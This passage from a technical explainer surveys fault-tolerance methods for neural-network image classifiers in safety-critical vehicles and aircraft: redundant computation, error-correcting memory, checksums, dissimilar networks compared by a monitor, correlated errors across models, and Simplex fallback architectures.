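An error would occur in one image out of ten, or three times a second for a camera that takes 30 images per second. A working chip at ground level is far more reliable, but the high error rate makes the effect of duplication easy to follow.

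With duplication, the layer performs about 211 million multiplications, and the two products disagree at least once in about 19% of images. Each disagreement requires only two more multiplications. An error goes undetected only if both products are wrong in the same way. The probability that both are wrong is 10⁻¹⁸ per operation, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per image. If each fault flips one of 32 bits at random, the two wrong products match in one case out of 32, which leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹² undetected errors per image. At 30 images per second, that is less than one undetected error per million hours.

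This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that faults affect the two products independently. If one fault in a million corrupts both products identically, for instance because of a disturbance in the power supply, about one undetected error will occur every 100 hours. Reducing the number of shared causes of faults is then much more useful than making each multiplier more reliable.

### What two equal products can hide

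A corrupted weight is the most important common cause. Both multiplications use the wrong weight and produce the same wrong product. The flag is "true", the counter stays at zero, and the error recurs at every position of the filter.

How often this happens depends on the environment. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026), which presents a neural-network accelerator for satellites, cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. An AlexNet with 43 output classes has roughly 57 million weights, or 1.8 billion bits at 32 bits each. At that rate, about one of these bits would flip every day in unprotected memory. The rate on the ground is far lower, but a car can run for much longer than a day without reloading the weights.

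A permanent fault remains hidden if both multiplications use the same broken circuit. Two separate multipliers would expose it, but every retry on the same pair would fail, and the loop would end only when the counter reached its limit. Doran and Veljanovska point out that a permanent fault makes a system with a single computing unit unusable, while a system with two units may be able to continue in a reduced mode.

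Duplicated multiplication also can't detect a multiplication that never took place. When Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 bit flips into an accelerator's unprotected controller, 7.42% led to wrong results and 1.48% made the accelerator hang. Most of the wrong results occurred because the controller skipped operations, for example after a counter jumped to its final value. Additions need protection too, because a flipped bit in the running sum can make a value wrong even if every product is correct. The algorithm allows redundant additions, but the published timing covers only redundant multiplications.

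### Protecting the stored weights

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each word of data and uses them to find flipped bits when the processor reads the word. A common scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), adds 7 check bits to 32 bits of data, or 22% more memory. It can correct one flipped bit per word, and can detect two but not locate them.

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) describes a method that sets a weight to zero if two of its bits have flipped, because a missing weight usually does less harm than a huge one. In tests on a small CNN for handwritten digits with one bit in ten flipped, accuracy was more than 300% higher than with error correction alone, but the method required 47.5% more circuit area. At that flip rate, however, about a fifth of the network's 16-bit weights contain three or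 more flipped bits, which is more than the error-correcting code can reliably detect. The result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in ordinary memory, where flips are rare.

A single particle that flips several neighbouring bits is a more realistic problem. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated particle strikes, a third of which flipped several neighbouring bits, and measured how much longer each method let a network run before its error grew by half. Across six benchmarks, SECDED extended this time by a median of 7%. Their own method, which estimates damaged weights from intact ones, extended it by 96%. But these networks estimate quantities instead of choosing classes, so the gains may differ for traffic-sign classification.

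Turco and colleagues look for signs of damaged weights in the network's intermediate results. They add up a layer's output values and stop the classification if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its usual mean. This caught the changed classifications that came from huge weights, which were 98.6% of all changed classifications. It also stopped about 1% of the damaged network's classifications even though they would have been correct. To find changes that this check misses, the system classifies about 21 test images whenever the two highest scores are close together. Any deviation from the stored correct results for these images reveals a damaged weight. The complete method covered 99.67% of changed classifications.

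In the paper, 5.5% of images had scores close enough to trigger the test. If each leads to 21 more classifications, the average is 1.2 extra classifications per image. The paper describes this extra computation as moderate, but running the whole network twice on every image would add less. Because a stuck bit stays stuck, the system could instead run the test images at fixed intervals. This would take less computation but could leave a damaged weight in use until the next test.

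*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) replaces the fixed thresholds with a second, much smaller neural network trained to detect unusual combinations of scores. For instance, the paper's digit classifier usually gives an image of a 7 fairly high scores for 1, 3 and 9 and its lowest score for 6. If 7 scores highest but 6 also scores highly, a weight has probably changed. In tests on five CNNs, the small network missed 4.6% to 8.6% of the misclassifications caused by damaged weights and raised a false alarm for 2.6% to 12% of correct answers. It added about 1% or less to the number of weights.

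Half of the cases in these tests were misclassifications, but on the road, damaged weights would be so rare that almost every alarm would be false. Even with a false alarm rate of 2.6%, a supervisor checking 30 camera images per second would raise about 47 false alarms a minute. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and classifying the image again after an alarm, which limits the harm but takes time. Developers can measure how often a learned supervisor misses damage, but they can't prove that it will detect every double bit flip in a word, as they can for SECDED.

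### Lockstep, voting, checksums and limits

Two lockstep processors run the same program at most a few clock cycles apart, while a comparator checks everything they send to the rest of the system. This detects control errors as well as arithmetic errors. If one processor skips an instruction, its next memory access no longer matches the other's. According to Doran and Veljanovska, carmakers use such pairs in anti-lock brakes, where a mismatch usually triggers a reset and returns control to the driver. Lockstep detects errors but does not correct them, and it requires a second processor and an interruption after each mismatch. Such interruptions would be a poor response for a chip with 128 processing elements, since a soft error in any of them would stop the whole classifier.

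Two complete computers can also run the same network, with a comparator checking only their final results. The comparator has to wait for the slower computer. In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues ran one object detector on two similar Nvidia boards, processing each of 500 images 100 times. The boards' running times had different distributions and different outliers. Doran and colleagues suspect that the operating system caused the outliers but could not explain the difference between the boards. A designer would have to set a waiting time long enough for both boards, or the comparator would report a delay as a fault.

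Triple voting runs three copies of a calculation and uses the majority result. It masks an error in one copy immediately, so the system doesn't need to reset or repeat the calculation. It needs at least three times the circuitry or three times the computation. In one FPGA design that Tedeschi and colleagues compare with their own, switching from separate tasks to triple voting raised the running time by 198% and the energy by 205%. Multiplying twice and repeating only after a mismatch corrects most soft errors with little more than twice the multiplications. Triple voting is better when even a short delay is unacceptable.

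Checksums require much less computation because they verify many results at once. Suppose three filters produce the values 5, −2 and 4 at some position. A fourth filter, whose weights are the sums of the other three filters' weights, must produce 7. If a fault changes the 4 to a 9, the three values add up to 12, and the mismatch reveals the error. For AlexNet's first layer, one such filter would require 1/96 (about 1%) more multiplications, and summing the outputs would take some 290,000 additions. A second set of checksums across positions can identify the wrong value, and the size of the mismatch gives the correction.

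Errors that cancel out escape a checksum. If another fault changes the 5 to a 0 at the same position, the total is 7 again. Detection therefore depends on the pattern of errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a checksum scheme called TR-ABFT caught none of ten injected faults when the errors were confined to one row of the matrix. Ten trials are few, but injecting the same faults in software gave the same result. The regularly spaced errors in the large GPU simulation also suggest testing checksums with groups of errors. With fractional numbers, a checksum also needs a tolerance for rounding, and errors below that tolerance go undetected.

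Cano-Páez and colleagues object that checksums protect operations but not necessarily the weights. Whether they protect the weights depends on when the sums are computed. If the system computes them just before using the weights, the sums include any corrupted weight and there is no mismatch. If the developer computes them in advance from intact weights and stores them separately, a weight that changes later will usually cause a mismatch. The stored sums can also become corrupted, which makes the system reject correct results.

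Activation limits are another protection that needs little computation. The developer records the range of values that each layer produces on normal images, and the system replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. If a layer normally produces values up to 20, an error of 10³⁸ becomes 20. The replacement value is still wrong, but it can do much less damage. Doran and Veljanovska note that this method takes less computation than redundant execution but more memory traffic, because the chip has to load the limits along with the weights. The limits don't correct a wrong value within the range, including one that a fault has set to zero.

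Limits are most useful for numbers stored with an exponent. Many small devices instead store weights as 8-bit integers, which cannot become extremely large. Ma and Bloom observe that this removes most catastrophic errors but makes each remaining bit more important. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by half its range, and the result can still lie within the permitted limits.

| Method | Effect on an error | Main cost | What can escape |
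|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply twice and retry | Detects it, then corrects it by repetition | Twice the multiplications | Corrupted weights, a broken multiplier used for both products, skipped operations |
| Lockstep processors | Detects it | A second processor and a reset after a mismatch | Wrong data that both processors read |
| Triple voting | Masks one wrong copy | Three times the circuitry or computation | Wrong shared data, faults in the voter |
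| Checksums | Detect it, and can correct a single wrong value | About 1% more multiplications in AlexNet's first layer, plus additions | Errors that cancel out or fall below the rounding tolerance |
| Activation limits | Mask extreme values | Loading the limits and comparing values with them | Any wrong value within the limits |

### Protecting only part of the network

Full duplication often takes more resources than a small device can spare, so several teams protect only the parts where errors do the most damage. *HarDNN* (2020) presents a method for finding those parts. It injects errors into each feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces, and measures how much they increase the network's loss, the number that training tries to minimise. An error can raise the loss without changing the classification, so experiments that would otherwise count as "no effect" still help identify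 vulnerable maps. The developer then duplicates the computation of the most vulnerable ones. For SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, 30% more computation made the network ten times as resilient. The ranking of the maps was similar under three models of how errors arise.

Doran and Veljanovska are more sceptical, citing this research for the finding that partial protection cannot guarantee reliable execution and that any improvement depends strongly on the network's architecture. A tenfold improvement is compatible with this objection. If soft errors changed one classification in a million, a network classifying 30 camera images per second would make such an error about every 9 hours. With ten times the resilience, the interval would be about 90 hours. Errors in the unprotected maps would still reach the output, and no calculation could rule out that one of them causes a stop sign to be misclassified.

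The overhead of other designs also depends on the network's architecture. Turco and colleagues describe a method that duplicates vulnerable maps and repeats uncertain classifications. It covered up to 99.78% of changed classifications but added 20% to 90% more computation, depending on the network. At 90%, it saves little compared with full duplication, which *HarDNN* describes as prohibitive for small systems. In an FPGA study that Tedeschi and colleagues summarise, tripling only the most sensitive layers used 6.7% more logic cells for a digit classifier but 56.2% more for a tiny network that identifies iris flowers.

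The objection does not apply to the hybrid classifier, because its designers guarantee only the execution of the octagon test. They therefore protect the edge filter whether or not it is especially vulnerable. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁹ errors per multiplication, the other 95 filters would still produce an error in 9.9% of images.

### An accelerator that can switch duplication on and off

Tedeschi and colleagues combine several of these methods in one chip design, Safe-NEureka. The accelerator has 16 processing elements in two halves of eight. In performance mode, each half works on a different part of the image. A satellite might use this mode to filter out cloudy photographs, where an occasional error is tolerable. To avoid a collision, where even an occasional error is unacceptable, it might use redundancy mode. Both halves then perform the same calculation, and a checker compares the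 results before the chip writes them to memory. If they differ, the chip repeats the calculation for that part of the image.

One half runs one clock cycle behind the other, so a brief disturbance that strikes both hits them at different steps and is less likely to cause identical errors. The design also has three copies of the controller with majority voting, and SECDED protects the data in memory and on the way to the accelerator.

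The researchers tested the design in a simulation of its individual logic gates. In each run, they injected one fault at a random place and time, either by flipping a stored bit or by disturbing a logic signal for one clock cycle. They used two small convolution layers, one with 1 × 1 filters and one with 3 × 3 filters, and injected 100,000 faults in each scenario.

| Outcome of an injected fault | Original accelerator | Safe-NEureka in redundancy mode |
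|---|---|---|
| No effect | 92.3% to 93.4% | 93.5% to 94.8% |
| Detected and corrected | – | 5.0% to 6.1% |
| Wrong result | 6.5% to 7.6% | 0.19% to 0.24% |
| Accelerator hangs | 0.08% to 0.09% | 0.05% to 0.09% |

This amounts to about 96% fewer faulty executions. The repetition corrected every error the checker detected. Most of the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters and error-correction circuits, which have no backup.

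The percentages apply only after a fault has occurred, so they must be multiplied by the number of faults per hour to give a failure rate. To keep wrong results below one in a million hours, the original accelerator could tolerate at most one fault about every nine years, and Safe-NEureka one about every 100 days. A "wrong result" is any wrong number in the layer's output, and many of these would not change the final classification. However, the test never injected two faults in the same run, and radiation increasingly flips several bits at once in modern chips.

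Redundancy mode reduces throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. The accelerator grows by only 15%, because the second calculation uses processing elements that the original design already contains. A small image classifier, ResNet-8, takes 1.83 milliseconds per image in redundancy mode and 0.94 in performance mode. On a 3 × 3 layer, performance mode also has about 5% lower throughput and 11% lower energy efficiency than the original accelerator.

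After a fault, Safe-NEureka rolls back and repeats only one part of a layer, which takes a fixed number of clock cycles. In simulated fault tests, this approach lost half its speed only at a million faults per second. Restarting the whole layer in software lost half at about 2,000 faults per second, because each fault wasted much more work.

A hybrid stop-sign classifier could run the edge filter in redundancy mode and most of the CNN in performance mode. The accelerator can switch modes only between jobs, so the edge filter would have to run as a separate job. The accelerator handles 3 × 3 filters, the size of a Sobel filter, but not the 11 × 11 filters in AlexNet's first layer, so the designers would need a different CNN.

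## Comparing two networks built differently

Running the same network twice repeats its mistakes. A second network, with a different architecture and different training images, may correctly classify an image that the first one misclassifies. Comparing their outputs can therefore catch model errors as well as hardware faults, provided that the networks don't make the same mistakes.

### Two detectors and a monitor

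*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera on the aircraft, and three possible uses for it. If the system only shows the signs to the pilot, a failure has minor effects and DAL D is enough. If it triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking when the aircraft passes a holding position without permission, it needs DAL C. If it steers the aircraft without a pilot, it needs DAL B or A. The system in the paper is for warning and braking.

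Two CNN-based object detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, process the same camera image in parallel. Each draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every object it finds and assigns the object a class. YOLOv2 does this in a single pass, which makes it fast. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies what is in them.

A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the results. If both detectors report the same class in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise, it sets a validity flag to "false". The flag lets the aircraft's other systems distinguish "no reliable answer" from "no sign", which they couldn't do if the monitor simply discarded the answer.

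### How much overlap counts as agreement

Two detectors almost never draw exactly the same box, so the monitor needs a measure of how well the boxes match. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two 100 × 100 pixel boxes offset sideways by 20 pixels share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is about 0.67.

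Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system's availability above 95%, meaning that the monitor should suppress fewer than one answer in 20. This test is lenient, because the two boxes in the example could be offset by 51 pixels, half their width, and still pass. They could also pass if one covered the whole sign and the other covered only a third of it.

The researchers chose the threshold from the overlaps they observed on test images, which had a mean of 0.66. They also report a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible because values between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The Beta distribution they fitted to the overlaps, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01, has a standard deviation of about 0.15.

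According to this curve, about 1.8% of overlaps fall below 0.32, and a threshold of 0.39 would still keep 95% of answers. Setting the threshold at 0.32 leaves some room for answers that the monitor suppresses because the classes differ. A threshold of 0.5, common in tests of object detectors, would suppress about 15%. The boxes may overlap so loosely because the test images came from the simulator used to train YOLOv2, while Faster R-CNN was trained on images from a different simulator.

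The threshold only controls how often the monitor withholds an answer because the detectors' boxes don't match closely enough in position. Raising it would do little to catch classification errors, since two detectors can draw nearly identical boxes around a sign and both misclassify it.

### Two DAL D networks in a DAL C system

The DAL C claim relies on an established technique in aircraft design. If two dissimilar components perform the same function and a monitor blocks their output when they disagree, each component may have a lower assurance level than the whole system. Here, two DAL D networks and a monitor are meant to form a DAL C system.

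The step down to DAL D matters because a CNN can meet the requirements there. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) treats the trained network as the detailed design from which programmers write the code. From DAL C upwards, but not at DAL D, the developer must trace such a design to its requirements and show that tests cover it, which the weights don't allow. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help either, because a network runs through the same few loops for every image. The paper cites a study in which one random input executed all of a network's code.

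For the DAL C system, Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 further objectives. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network models, without running the final program on aircraft hardware. They justified the remaining five, which include traceability and test coverage, by citing the dissimilar networks and the monitor. The design thus replaces evidence about what happens inside each network, which works only if the networks rarely fail together.

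The paper's title calls the system "certifiable". This is the researchers' own assessment, and no aviation authority has certified the system. Aviation standards for machine learning are still in preparation. The case study also leaves out the camera and its image processing, which both networks depend on. A dirty lens or an overexposed image would be a common-cause failure, affecting both networks at once.

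### Keeping the networks apart

To make shared mistakes less likely, the system's requirements call for differences at several levels.

| Measure | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | YOLOv2, with a 19-layer CNN at its core | Faster R-CNN, with a 50-layer CNN at its core |
| Language | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One person | Another person |
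| Hardware | Required to differ, but not part of the tests | Required to differ, but not part of the tests |

Different people or groups must also verify the two networks. The separate image sets are probably the most valuable measure, because a network learns from examples, and neither network would learn what was missing from a shared set.

The two image sets follow the same requirements. They cover three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second would cross that range in 0.6 seconds. If the requirements omit a condition, such as a sign half covered by snow, both sets may lack it. All of the images are simulated, so the study cannot show how either network performs on photographs of real signs.

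Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often both networks were wrong on the same image. They give an average precision of 100% for Faster R-CNN on its test set, and they regard the distribution of overlaps as consistent with the networks' dissimilarity. But the overlaps measure how much the two networks' boxes differ, and are weak evidence of whether the networks misread the same signs. Even if all 552 images listed in the published overview of the data had been test images, a joint failure that occurs once in 1,000 images would probably not have appeared.

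### When both networks are wrong

If each network is wrong on a share p of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share p². *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) stresses that multiplying the error rates is correct only under this assumption. Otherwise, the calculation must include the correlation ρ between the errors.

Let the variable A equal 1 when the first network is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let B do the same for the second. Each variable has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is the probability that both are wrong minus p², and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation:

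ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint failure probability gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each network is wrong on 1% of images (p = 0.01), two independent networks are both wrong on 0.0001 of images, or one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises this to 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about one in 900. That is about 11 times the rate for independent networks, but still about a ninth of the rate at which a single network is wrong.

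When errors are rare but correlated, the probability that both networks fail is roughly ρ × p, where ρ is the correlation between their errors and p is each network's error rate. Lowering p therefore reduces joint failures less than it would if the errors were independent. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, joint failures become 100 times rarer under independence but only about 11 times rarer at a correlation of 0.1.

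Networks can have correlated errors even if they share no data, code or developers, because some images are harder than others. Suppose one image in 100 is badly overexposed, and each network misreads half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Each network then has an error rate of about 1%. Even if each one independently misreads a random half of the overexposed images, both are wrong on about 0.25% of all images, which gives a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors.

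When both networks misclassify an image, the error gets past the monitor only if they agree on the same wrong class with enough overlap. If one reads a stop sign as "yield" and the other as "no entry", the monitor suppresses the answer because the classes differ. If errors were spread evenly over the 42 wrong classes of GTSRB, two wrong networks would agree about once in 42 times. Real errors are much less even, since a network that misreads an 80 km/h sign is more likely to report 60 km/h than "no entry". *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems that both misread an image choose the same wrong class, corrected for chance.

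The comparison also fails to reveal a sign that both networks miss, because their empty outputs match. This is the most serious failure for a system that should warn of a holding position.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The objection to assuming independence is older than modern neural networks and comes from N-version programming, where several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984, the researchers ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs.

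Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those too, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected if their failures were independent.

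The researchers believed that the specification did not cause these shared faults. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be 0. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult.

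Knight and Leveson showed that multiplying programs' failure rates can greatly overestimate the reliability of the combined system. They studied only one task, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. They also describe systems that respond to a disagreement much as the runway monitor does. The flap control of the Airbus A310, for example, ran two different programs and disconnected if their results differed by too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Like the runway monitor, such a system cannot detect an error when both of its channels make the same mistake.

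In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Many of these also failed together, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Even so, majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

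### How often image classifiers fail together

For traffic signs, the best evidence comes from *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025). They trained three CNNs with different architectures on GTSRB and combined their predictions on half of the test set, about 6,315 images. AlexNet classified 94.17% correctly, VGG16 97.37% and EfficientNetB0 98.13%. A majority vote reached 97.88%, slightly less than EfficientNetB0 alone.

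A majority vote among three networks can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. The vote failed on about 134 images, so two or more networks were wrong on at least that many. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 19. Unlike the runway networks, the three CNNs were trained on the same images, which probably increased their shared errors.

Gao and colleagues did better by adding the networks' softmax scores for each class, giving safer networks more weight. This method classified 98.40% of the images correctly, about 17 more images than EfficientNetB0 alone. The gain is small for a test set with 30 pictures of every sign. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of which mistakes are dangerous, which sets the weights. They penalise reading a stop sign as a speed limit most heavily but assign no risk to reading it as "go right", although the car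 may miss the stop in either case.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven object detectors in all 21 possible pairs on images from a driving simulator. Depending on the pair, both detectors were wrong on 7% to 16% of objects, counting missed objects and false detections. The published figures also show how often at least one detector was wrong. Adding these two rates gives the sum of the detectors' individual error rates, from which the correlation between their errors can be estimated. The estimates below treat all objects as one pool and assume that the detectors in a pair have equal error rates.

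| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |

Detectors with different architectures shared fewer errors than two versions of YOLO, which supports pairing YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN. But even in the best pair, both detectors were wrong together almost twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and no voting rule can recover the right answer when every detector is wrong.

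Adding detectors reduces the shared errors further. With five detectors, the share of objects that all of them got wrong fell to 4.4%, compared with 19.4% for YOLOv8n alone. But a system that reports only unanimous detections loses every object that any of the five misses. Its mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 0.522 to 0.410. The runway monitor also requires agreement, but between only two networks.

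Larger differences in design don't necessarily remove shared errors. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten very different classifiers, from decision trees to CNNs and transformers, to identify crops and other land cover from the light spectrum of each pixel in an aerial image. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in each of five training runs. In one run, among the pixels that all ten misclassified, 83% of the wrong answers confused the same two classes. The runway monitor would let such errors through. Road and airport signs are more distinctive than crop spectra, but the speed limit signs in GTSRB differ only in their digits.

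*Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. Because of these correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to no more than about three independent voters.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a lower figure, an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23 between different image networks. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and it equals the correlation ρ when both networks have the same error rate. If this value applied to two sign classifiers with 1% error each, both would be wrong on about one image in 420.

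Kappa can make networks look more independent than they are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when two networks differ greatly in accuracy. For example, if one network is wrong on 1% of images and the other is wrong on those same images plus another 4%, kappa is only 0.32, even though the weaker network never corrects a mistake by the stronger one. A designer should therefore report the share of images that both networks get wrong as well as the correlation.

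### Hard images and wrong labels

Some shared errors come from the images themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found that five CNNs misclassified the same photographs of skin lesions far more often than chance would explain. They showed 190 of these photographs to six experienced dermatologists, along with 80 that all the CNNs had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnoses, again measured by kappa, was 0.08 on the misclassified photographs and 0.61 on the others. Poor image quality, especially blur, explained part of the difference. Adding another network would probably not help much with a blurred photograph, though taking a sharper one might.

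Wrong labels can also inflate the count of shared errors. If a yield sign has the label "stop", two networks that answer "yield" will appear to share an error although both are right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that images most classifiers get wrong are more likely than others to have wrong labels. People therefore need to check joint failures one by one before using them to estimate a correlation.

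### Testing for independence

Designers can test whether two networks make errors independently instead of assuming it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) considers a driverless freight train with two channels that detect obstacles on the track. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, which supports the claim that their hardware fails independently. For classification errors, the paper proposes a chi-squared test that compares the number of joint errors with the number expected under independence.

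Testing whether two networks fail independently requires enough images for joint errors to appear. If each network has an error rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 images should contain 0.1 joint errors on average if the networks are independent and 1.1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Finding no joint errors would be unsurprising in both cases. With 10,000 images, the expected numbers are 1 and 11, which are much easier to tell apart.

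These images would have to show different physical signs, because 30 photographs of one bleached sign in GTSRB's test set could produce more joint failures than the 14 expected at a correlation of 0.1.

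## Letting a verified conventional detector override the network

When its two networks disagree, the runway monitor can only withhold an answer. It does not specify what the aircraft should do next. A Simplex architecture adds a fallback. A capable but unverified component is in control until a monitor finds that its next action could be dangerous, and then a simple, verified component takes over.

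### The Simplex principle

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast, complicated one. The system runs the fast program first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order of the output in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

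This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A monitor often can't determine whether a steering command is correct, so Sha proposes the easier test of whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest, even when a better command exists. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

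Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the expected faults. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, address the first two points on a single chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, runs the neural network under Linux in one machine and the monitor, sensors and backup controller in the other. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can switch to the backup, as it would after a dangerous command.

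Proving the backup controller safe in advance can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, the checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

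### From laser pulses to the brakes

A monitor for steering commands is of little use if the car's computer fails to detect the truck ahead. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but the pattern led them to apply Simplex to obstacle detection.

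Their mission layer is Baidu's Apollo 5.0, a complete self-driving program that uses neural networks to find and classify objects and then plans a path around them. The safety layer has no learned components. It uses a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and Depth Clustering, a geometric program that separates obstacles from the road.

Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer checks each obstacle on its own list that the mission layer has not found. It calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, given the car's planned path and the farthest the obstacle could move. If they could, it applies the brakes. It can also limit the car's speed so that there is always enough room to stop.

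To decide whether both layers have found the same obstacle, the safety layer needs only the obstacle's distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Overestimating the distance can cause a collision, so the designers have to set a limit on that error, while underestimating it causes only needless braking. The safety layer also doesn't need to find an obstacle that is completely hidden behind another, because a car that stops before the nearer one won't hit the one behind it.

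The safety layer overrides the mission layer only while the mission layer fails to detect an obstacle. Suppose a deer jumps into the road and the mission layer's networks miss it. The safety layer brakes, which reduces the speed of any impact and gives the networks more time. Once they detect the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Swerving might cause a worse crash with another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two outcomes. The guarantee therefore covers failures to detect an obstacle, but not bad decisions about one the networks have detected.

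### When the detector is certain to find an obstacle

Bansal and colleagues consider it impractical to prove properties of a network as large as driving requires. Depth Clustering, a conventional detector, is simple enough to analyse by hand, and in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) work out which obstacles it must find.

The example LiDAR has 64 lasers stacked at different angles, 2.18 metres above the road. In any one direction, the lowest beam hits the road about 7 metres away and higher beams land farther out. The program draws a line between each pair of neighbouring points and calculates its slope. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a truck, where one point lies directly above the other. The program marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

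If two beams hit a vertical obstacle, the program is certain to find it. If the line from the road to the lower point has a slope of 30 degrees, the slope changes by 30 degrees at the lower point and by 60 at the upper one. Whatever the first slope is, the two changes add up to 90 degrees, so one of them must be at least 45, far above the threshold.

If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on where the previous beam hit the road. For a point 10 centimetres above the road, the slope is 14 degrees if the last road point is 40 centimetres in front of it, so the program finds the obstacle. If the last road point is 2 metres in front, the slope is only 3 degrees and the program misses the obstacle.

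The gaps between beams widen with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two beams to hit it. Bansal and colleagues calculate the minimum height at each distance and draw a straight line that never falls below these values. This gives a simple condition for an obstacle of height y at distance x:

y ≥ kx + b
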